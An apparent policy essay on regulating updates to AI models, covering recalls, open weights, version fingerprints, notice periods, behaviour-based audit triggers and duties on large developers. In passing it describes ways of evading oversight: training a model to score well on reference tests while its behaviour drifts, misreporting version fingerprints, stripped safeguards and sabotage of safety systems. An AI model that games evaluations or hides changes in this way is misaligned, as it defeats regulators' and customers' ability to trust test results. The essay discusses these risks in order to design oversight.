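Companies have some reason to fear the word "recall". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in 2023 that the term was outdated and wrong for an over-the-air update. A recall can produce alarming headlines and lawsuits even if the repair takes a few minutes and the owner never visits a garage. If every report required weeks of legal review, a company might leave a fault in place while its lawyers decided whether it counted as a defect.

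This is a good argument against requiring permission or a full report before an urgent fix, but a much weaker one against requiring a report afterwards. Waymo decided to fix the school-bus fault 33 days before it decided on a recall, so the filing didn't delay that repair. The FDA's ten-day reporting period starts when a company begins the correction, so the company can protect patients before it files the report.

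But a deadline based on what a company "should have known" leaves room for dispute. Waymo's engineers identified the school-bus behaviour in October, and its Safety Board decided on the recall in December after comparing the risk with human drivers' behaviour. Requiring companies to report every suspected fault within days might lead them to investigate less or avoid writing down suspicions, but letting them wait until they had formally decided there was a defect would allow them to put off the decision.

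Cursor releases checkpoints so often that nobody would read a recall notice for each one. Recall duties would be manageable only if they were limited to corrections of safety defects. The provider would still need to record its other updates, because one that looked like a routine improvement might later turn out to have fixed a dangerous fault.

Sending the notices could be easier for the provider of a hosted model than for a carmaker that has to find the current owner of a ten-year-old car. M's provider could notify the app maker, which could then contact subscribers. NHTSA's report form for faulty equipment already has a section for manufacturers that bought the equipment to install in their own products. The app maker would need records of who used the app and when, but keeping every medical conversation in case of a recall would create a serious privacy risk.

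### Weights the developer cannot reach

A developer that has published a model's weights can't repair every copy. It can take the file down and release a corrected version, but people can keep running the original on their own computers. They may also have fine-tuned the model or rounded its weights, so their copies no longer match the original content hash.

The EU's AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure aimed at returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, but the Act's definition of recall mentions only systems. Returning downloaded weights would achieve little, since whoever returned them could keep a copy. A recall would have to mean deleting the weights or no longer using them, and only the person who holds the copy can do either.

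The developer could still publish the hashes of the affected files, describe the fault and supply a tested replacement. It could also contact companies that host the model, such as Together AI and Groq. This might protect many users fairly quickly, because each host can replace the model for all its customers. But the developer could never report a completion rate like Tesla's 98.8%, because it wouldn't know how many copies existed.

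Aviation regulators deal with part of this problem through airworthiness directives, which can forbid anyone to operate an aircraft until they correct a dangerous condition. A similar order for AI could bind companies that run the affected weights, even if they had no contract with the developer. It would be much less effective against a private user with a copy on a laptop, and least effective against someone who wanted the model because of the fault, such as a criminal using weights that had lost their safeguards.

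## Proposals for attaching duties to versions, behaviour or developers

Recalls, warranties and injury claims often depend on knowing which version was in service on a particular day, and M's provider may be the only company that knows. Several recent proposals would change this. Some attach duties to each identified version of a model. Others attach duties to measured changes in behaviour or to the company that develops the model, which avoids the question of what counts as a release.

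### A version record in every response

Facchini proposes that every API response name both the model the customer requested and the model that answered, and include a fingerprint, a short code that identifies the system's configuration. The provider would produce this record and the customer would store it. Because every response would have one, nobody would first have to decide whether an update was important.

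The app maker's log for 15 September 2027 could then link the answer the injured user received to particular weights and a particular filter. The app maker would have to keep the log for more than three years, because the user can sue until 1 February 2031. But the log needn't contain the conversation, so keeping it would be less of a privacy risk than keeping every medical question in case of a recall.

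A model name alone would not be enough to identify a version. When Facchini repeated the bias test after five weeks, claude-fable-5-1's preference for elite universities had grown, but the API still returned the same model name. A fingerprint that covered the filters and serving software might have shown whether Anthropic had changed anything in between.

A dishonest provider could leave a component out of the fingerprint or report the wrong model, and the customer couldn't tell. The rule would therefore need a regulator with the power to inspect deployment records. If outside tests showed that M's answers had changed sharply but its fingerprint hadn't, the regulator could require the provider to show that its records were accurate. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of 13 developers and hosts and found that none fully connects a published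 safety evaluation to the version in service.

### Notice periods and audits after a change

The AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its life. But Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to a model that another company supplies. A statute could require the supplier to announce each replacement or retirement in advance and keep the old version running until the announced date. The supplier would have to prove when it gave notice, which is easy if it sent an email.

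Facchini leaves the length of notice open. It should depend on how long customers need for testing. An app maker that needs 90 days to test would not finish in time under a 60-day rule, while six months' notice would also give it time to fix any problems it found.

The rule would need an exception for urgent safety fixes, which providers could abuse by calling a cost-saving change a safety measure. If previews required shorter notice, providers could also keep a model in "preview". Requiring providers to record their reason on the day of the change would make it riskier to give a false one.

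Facchini also wants model changes, not just the calendar, to trigger new audits. A retirement notice, a redirect or a changed fingerprint would each require the organisation using the model to repeat the audit, and the provider would have to announce the change. Anyone who claims that an old result is still valid would have to prove it. The New York employer could then no longer rely on its audit from 15 December 2026 after the new weights arrived on 1 March 2027, unless it could show that the new weights made no relevant difference.

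Auditing every release could be expensive. DeepSeek's ten releases under one name in nineteen months would have required ten audits, compared with two under a yearly rule. At 5,400 calls per audit, the size of Facchini's test on one pitch, that is 54,000 calls instead of 10,800. The calls may be cheap, but an independent auditor's time is not. For a product like Cursor's Tab, which can change several times a day, a full audit after every change would be impossible.

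As with routine monitoring for silent updates, auditors could run a quick test first and do a full audit only if it showed a difference. To make the results comparable, Facchini recommends keeping the exact prompts and scoring rules, down to the currency and rounding. Otherwise, an auditor could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

### Triggers based on behaviour

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty:

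| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores or in which requests the model refuses, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model fully again |
| Drift | A measurable change in answers to a large set of prompts, such as more answers in the wrong format | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to instructions, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, thinking time or the way text is split into tokens | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

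A capability trigger could also lead regulators to reconsider which company counts as the provider.

The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because the provider only has to report what it altered. It would have required the provider to disclose M's new filter of 18 January 2027 even if nobody could measure the filter's effect. The other triggers need numerical limits. Abraham and Bucknall describe theirs as illustrative, and do not settle which behaviours matter or how much change is too much.

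Under either trigger, the provider should also compare each version with an older baseline, as manufacturers do under the FDA's change plans. Otherwise, a series of small changes could add up to a large one while each stays below the limit.

Ferrario and Hatherley suggest sorting systems into levels, so that a change within a level doesn't require a new assessment. In their simplified example, the borders are at 68% and 90% accuracy, so a fall from 91% to 89% would require a new assessment but a fall from 96% to 91% wouldn't. They think a sliding scale would cause too many reassessments over small changes. But a system with an accuracy close to 90% could cross the border repeatedly by chance, so the rule should require a second test to confirm the result. The fall from 96% to 91% might still matter to users, so Ferrario and Hatherley want separate limits for telling them about changes within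 a level.

A provider could evade the capability and drift triggers by training its model to do well on the reference tests while the model's behaviour changed in other ways. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, and accept that neither would fully solve the problem. Facchini cites a comparable case from ride-sharing. After platforms changed what drivers could see about a ride request, researchers no longer found discrimination when drivers accepted rides, but did find it when drivers cancelled them.

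Outsiders also need permission to test. Many providers' terms discourage benchmarking, so Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, audits or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, notify the provider within a set period and have no commercial purpose.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper, proves that tests of a model's visible answers can't reliably determine whether the model will stay safe and honest after an update. Duties triggered by a model's behaviour would therefore work only if providers repeated the tests after each update.

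*Who judges the judges?* (2026) goes further and proposes that a panel of language models continuously check live answers against legal requirements. This could catch failures that involve no update, such as a harmful answer to a question nobody had thought to test. But the judges are models too, so an update to one of them could be mistaken for a change in M.

### Sorting updates by risk

A full safety assessment after every update would waste effort on trivial changes. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an OECD.AI post drawing on research by the non-profit The Future Society, recommends basing the level of review on the type of update. Updates that add capabilities or features, or bring a model to new platforms, would get a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements would get a simpler one or none. The post says that safety improvements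 "should be encouraged" but doesn't specify what review they would need.

The Future Society's researchers analysed 143 updates from five developers between October 2023 and January 2025 and found that 61.1% could increase systemic risk, while only 4.8% focused on safety and security. The 61.1% includes updates that added features or widened availability, whether or not they caused any harm. If every update in the 61.1% had needed a comprehensive assessment, the five companies would have carried out about 87 in sixteen months, or roughly one per company per month.

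That seems manageable for Google or OpenAI, though some of the assessments would be hard to justify. The post's examples include launching the Gemini app on iPhones. More users can mean more harm, but putting an existing model on a new phone rarely calls for the same tests as giving it new abilities.

A bigger weakness is that the provider has to classify an update before knowing its full effects. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, so it might well have chosen the lightest review for the version it withdrew days later. The provider should therefore have to show that an update belongs in a lighter category. Otherwise, it could split a major change into several minor ones, or call a filter a safety improvement without checking how many legitimate questions it blocked.

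The post cites the EU's Code of Practice as a useful precedent. If a provider derives a new model from one it has already assessed, without adding capabilities or weakening the safeguards, it doesn't have to start the assessment again. Applying this rule to updates would save work while still requiring some evidence that the new version was no more dangerous.

### Tests before the customer accepts an update

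Chishti and colleagues propose that customers decide whether an update is safe for their own software. Each customer writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements rather than a legal agreement, and then groups its tests by type of risk. If the new version fails in any group, a "compatibility gate" blocks the update until someone reviews it.

For example, a new version of an assistant that writes code for databases might have to pass more than 95% of the programming tests, format every structured output correctly and produce no security violations. Separate requirements matter because the average score can improve even when the new version introduces faults.

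The researchers tried 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Code for logging in and querying databases remained fairly stable across models, but structured output changed more. Sonnet 4 wrote one program in JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, which a person might not mind but which could break software that expects an exact format. Most of these comparisons were between models with different names, so they show that the method can find incompatibilities but don't measure how often silent updates cause them.

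Three to five runs per prompt are also too few for the thresholds in the example. A model that passes 90% of the time would pass five runs in a row 59% of the time (0.9⁵ = 0.59). To be 95% confident that the pass rate is above 95%, the customer needs 59 passes in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. But a model with a true pass rate of 97% would pass all 59 only about one time in six. To avoid rejecting most good updates, the customer would have to run many more tests and allow a few failures.

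No law requires these tests, so the customer doesn't have to prove anything to a regulator. It could set easy requirements, or lower them if an update failed because it wanted the new features. The provider can also make the tests useless by redirecting requests to another model. The customer can refuse an update only while the old version is still available.

### Duties on large developers

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares AI companies to banks. A drug company can't normally make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, but a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe financial product risky. US law therefore regulates many financial firms as organisations, and drugs as individual products. A hosted model is more like a bank account than a pill, because its safety depends on what the company does every day.

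The sample rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The developer might have to report regularly on major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or running, and on how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capabilities or the risk of severe harm.

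It wouldn't matter whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new product, so M's provider couldn't avoid disclosure by keeping the name M. Nobody would have to compare the training compute with a legal threshold. The parties could still disagree about whether a decision was "major", and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that risks will remain hard to measure. But the parties would then be debating how dangerous the system is, which is more useful than debating what to call it.

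Duties on the company can also cover dangers that aren't tied to a release date, such as a model used only inside the company, the theft of a valuable training method, or an employee who sabotages a safety system.

A company might try to avoid these duties by splitting $1.5 billion of spending equally between two subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the split would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers. Under their sample wording, a developer that spent $1.1 billion in 2026 but $900 million a year afterwards would be covered in 2027 and exempt in 2028, even if millions of people still used its models. A better rule would keep the duties in force until the company retired those models.

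US states have already adopted a mixed approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how state bills often combine training compute with the cost of that compute or the developer's revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a reasonable intermediate step. The states disagree about who should check compliance. Legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from the California and New York bills before they became law, but Illinois requires independent audits.

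Without outside checks, a company can satisfy the rule with paperwork. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that, within two years, all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises. ARI is an advocacy group that wants stricter federal rules, but its general concern is sound, because a duty to follow one's own safety framework provides little protection if the company can weaken the framework whenever it becomes inconvenient.

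### Auditing a whole class of models

Another way to deal with frequent updates is to look for properties that persist across them. Facchini suggests testing each provider's successive models for the same bias. The preference for founders from elite universities appeared in every run on the original pitch, so an investor had good reason to expect it in the next model too.

An auditor could publish a yearly report on the main providers' models and add each new model when it came out. The auditor would have to show that the bias was common to the class of models, and a company that wanted to ignore the warning would have to show that its model was an exception.

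The method is much better for warning of bias than for certifying that a model is free of it. Facchini's data show that one bias persisted, not that a model without a bias will have unbiased successors. The size of an effect can also change a great deal. The preference for female founders increased in three of the four pairs of old and new models, and in DeepSeek's it rose from d = 0.19 to d = 0.54. A class audit could give a bank reason to expect bias in any model it bought, but could not establish whether that model would meet a numerical limit.

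Providers could respond by correcting only the bias that the published measure captures and leaving related biases in place. Auditors would need to vary the tests and examine both decisions and amounts, because DeepSeek's gap shrank in one and grew in the other.

### When users change the model

All these proposals become harder to apply if models learn from each user. Wilf-Townsend argues that there would then be at least as many models as users. The computing power used in training and audits before release would both reveal less about what a particular copy could do. For example, a copy used in a university laboratory might gradually acquire dangerous knowledge that the tested version lacked.

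Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning would also strain rules for large developers, because the developer knows most about the technology but users would increasingly shape the result. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* makes a similar point about safety training. The developer now has the last chance to correct a model before people use it, but would lose that advantage if the model kept learning after release.

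In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer prevents its model from discriminating by race. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent's everyday use unintentionally makes it discriminate against clients. The agent caused the final change but may have had no way to notice it. The developer could have recognised the problem but didn't make the change. The software company falls somewhere between them because it knew the industry and chose to adapt a general tool to it.

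One reply is that the developer still decides whether the model can learn from users, which parts can change and whether a user can reset it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would probably cover those decisions, even if nothing the model learned afterwards was important enough on its own to disclose. They also argue that continual learning undermines compute thresholds, because if everyday use counts as training, a popular model could cross the threshold just by answering questions. On this view, continual learning weakens the case for rules about models more than the case for rules about companies.

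This reply is convincing for copies that the developer hosts, because the developer can limit, monitor and withdraw them. It is much weaker if the model learns on a user's own computer. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe rules for organisations as a foundation that needs other measures. They warn that such rules work poorly when weights can be downloaded or responsibility is divided, and suggest monitoring after release as a possible way to address continual learning. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which would be subject to such rules.

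Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that evaluators should study how a system develops with experience instead of treating it as finished. For the symptom app, a tester might simulate six months of conversations, including some with users who try to teach it bad advice, and repeat the medical tests every week. Systems already change with experience to some extent, because memory features can change what a system tells one user without altering its weights.

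Monitoring every personal copy of M would require a lot of storage. If each copy differed from the original by 100 megabytes, saving one version a day for a million users would take 36.5 million gigabytes a year. The provider could save copies less often, but might then lose the version that gave a harmful answer. Continuously monitoring what each copy had learned could also expose users' private medical conversations.

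### Three changes to M under each proposal

The table assumes that M's provider spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development, and that the app maker is a small company.

| Proposal | New filter, 18 January 2027 | New weights, 1 March 2027 | App maker's fine-tune, 10 June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version record | New fingerprint | New model identifier and fingerprint | New identifier for the app maker's version |
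| Notice set by law | None if urgent, but a dated record afterwards | Advance notice, with the old weights still available | None from the provider, because the app maker chose the change |
| Audit after a change | Short test, then a full audit if results differ | New audit | New audit |
| Behaviour triggers | Logged disclosure, and more if refusals change enough | Full evaluation or new documentation if the change is large enough | Possibly a fresh look at who counts as the provider |
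| Review by type of update | Light, if the filter really improves safety | Comprehensive if the weights add capabilities | The app maker may take over part of the risk management |
| Customer's own tests | Can reveal a problem, but the app maker can't refuse the filter | The app maker stays on the old snapshot until the new one passes | The app maker tests before release |
| Duties on large developers | Disclosure only if the risk is major | Disclosure if the decision is major | None for the app maker |
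| Class audit | No separate audit | The auditor adds the new weights to the series | Outside the audit unless it includes customers' versions |

Only a version record would reliably help the injured user identify all three changes. Disclosure by M's provider would cover the changes to M's filter and weights but not necessarily the app maker's change, which was the last one before the injury.

### Who would pay

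Version records and logs of changed components would probably cost the least, because a provider already needs to know what it is running. Notice periods would cost more, since the provider would have to keep old models running on expensive hardware. Notice periods would help small customers most, because a large company may be able to negotiate a longer period, as Together AI allows, while a small one usually has to accept the standard terms.

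Customer testing puts the burden on the companies least able to bear it. If the app maker had three groups of tests and needed 59 answers in each, a doctor would have to check 177 answers. At five minutes each, that is almost 15 hours for every update. A thousand small companies might do much the same work, though each would still need some tests for its own product. A shared class audit could spread part of the cost, but it wouldn't check whether this app recognised a heart attack.

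The biggest developers could afford full evaluations after every large change in capability, but these would be a serious burden for a new competitor. A size threshold like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would spare small developers, including any with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread far beyond the leading companies. Goemans and colleagues add that licences for developers could protect established companies from competition.

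A small company can avoid some of these problems by running a model with public weights on its own computers. As Facchini notes, the company then controls the model, so an ordinary audit stays valid until the company changes it. But the company would have to pay for the hardware and install safety fixes itself. If the developer later found a fault, nobody could be sure of reaching the company.
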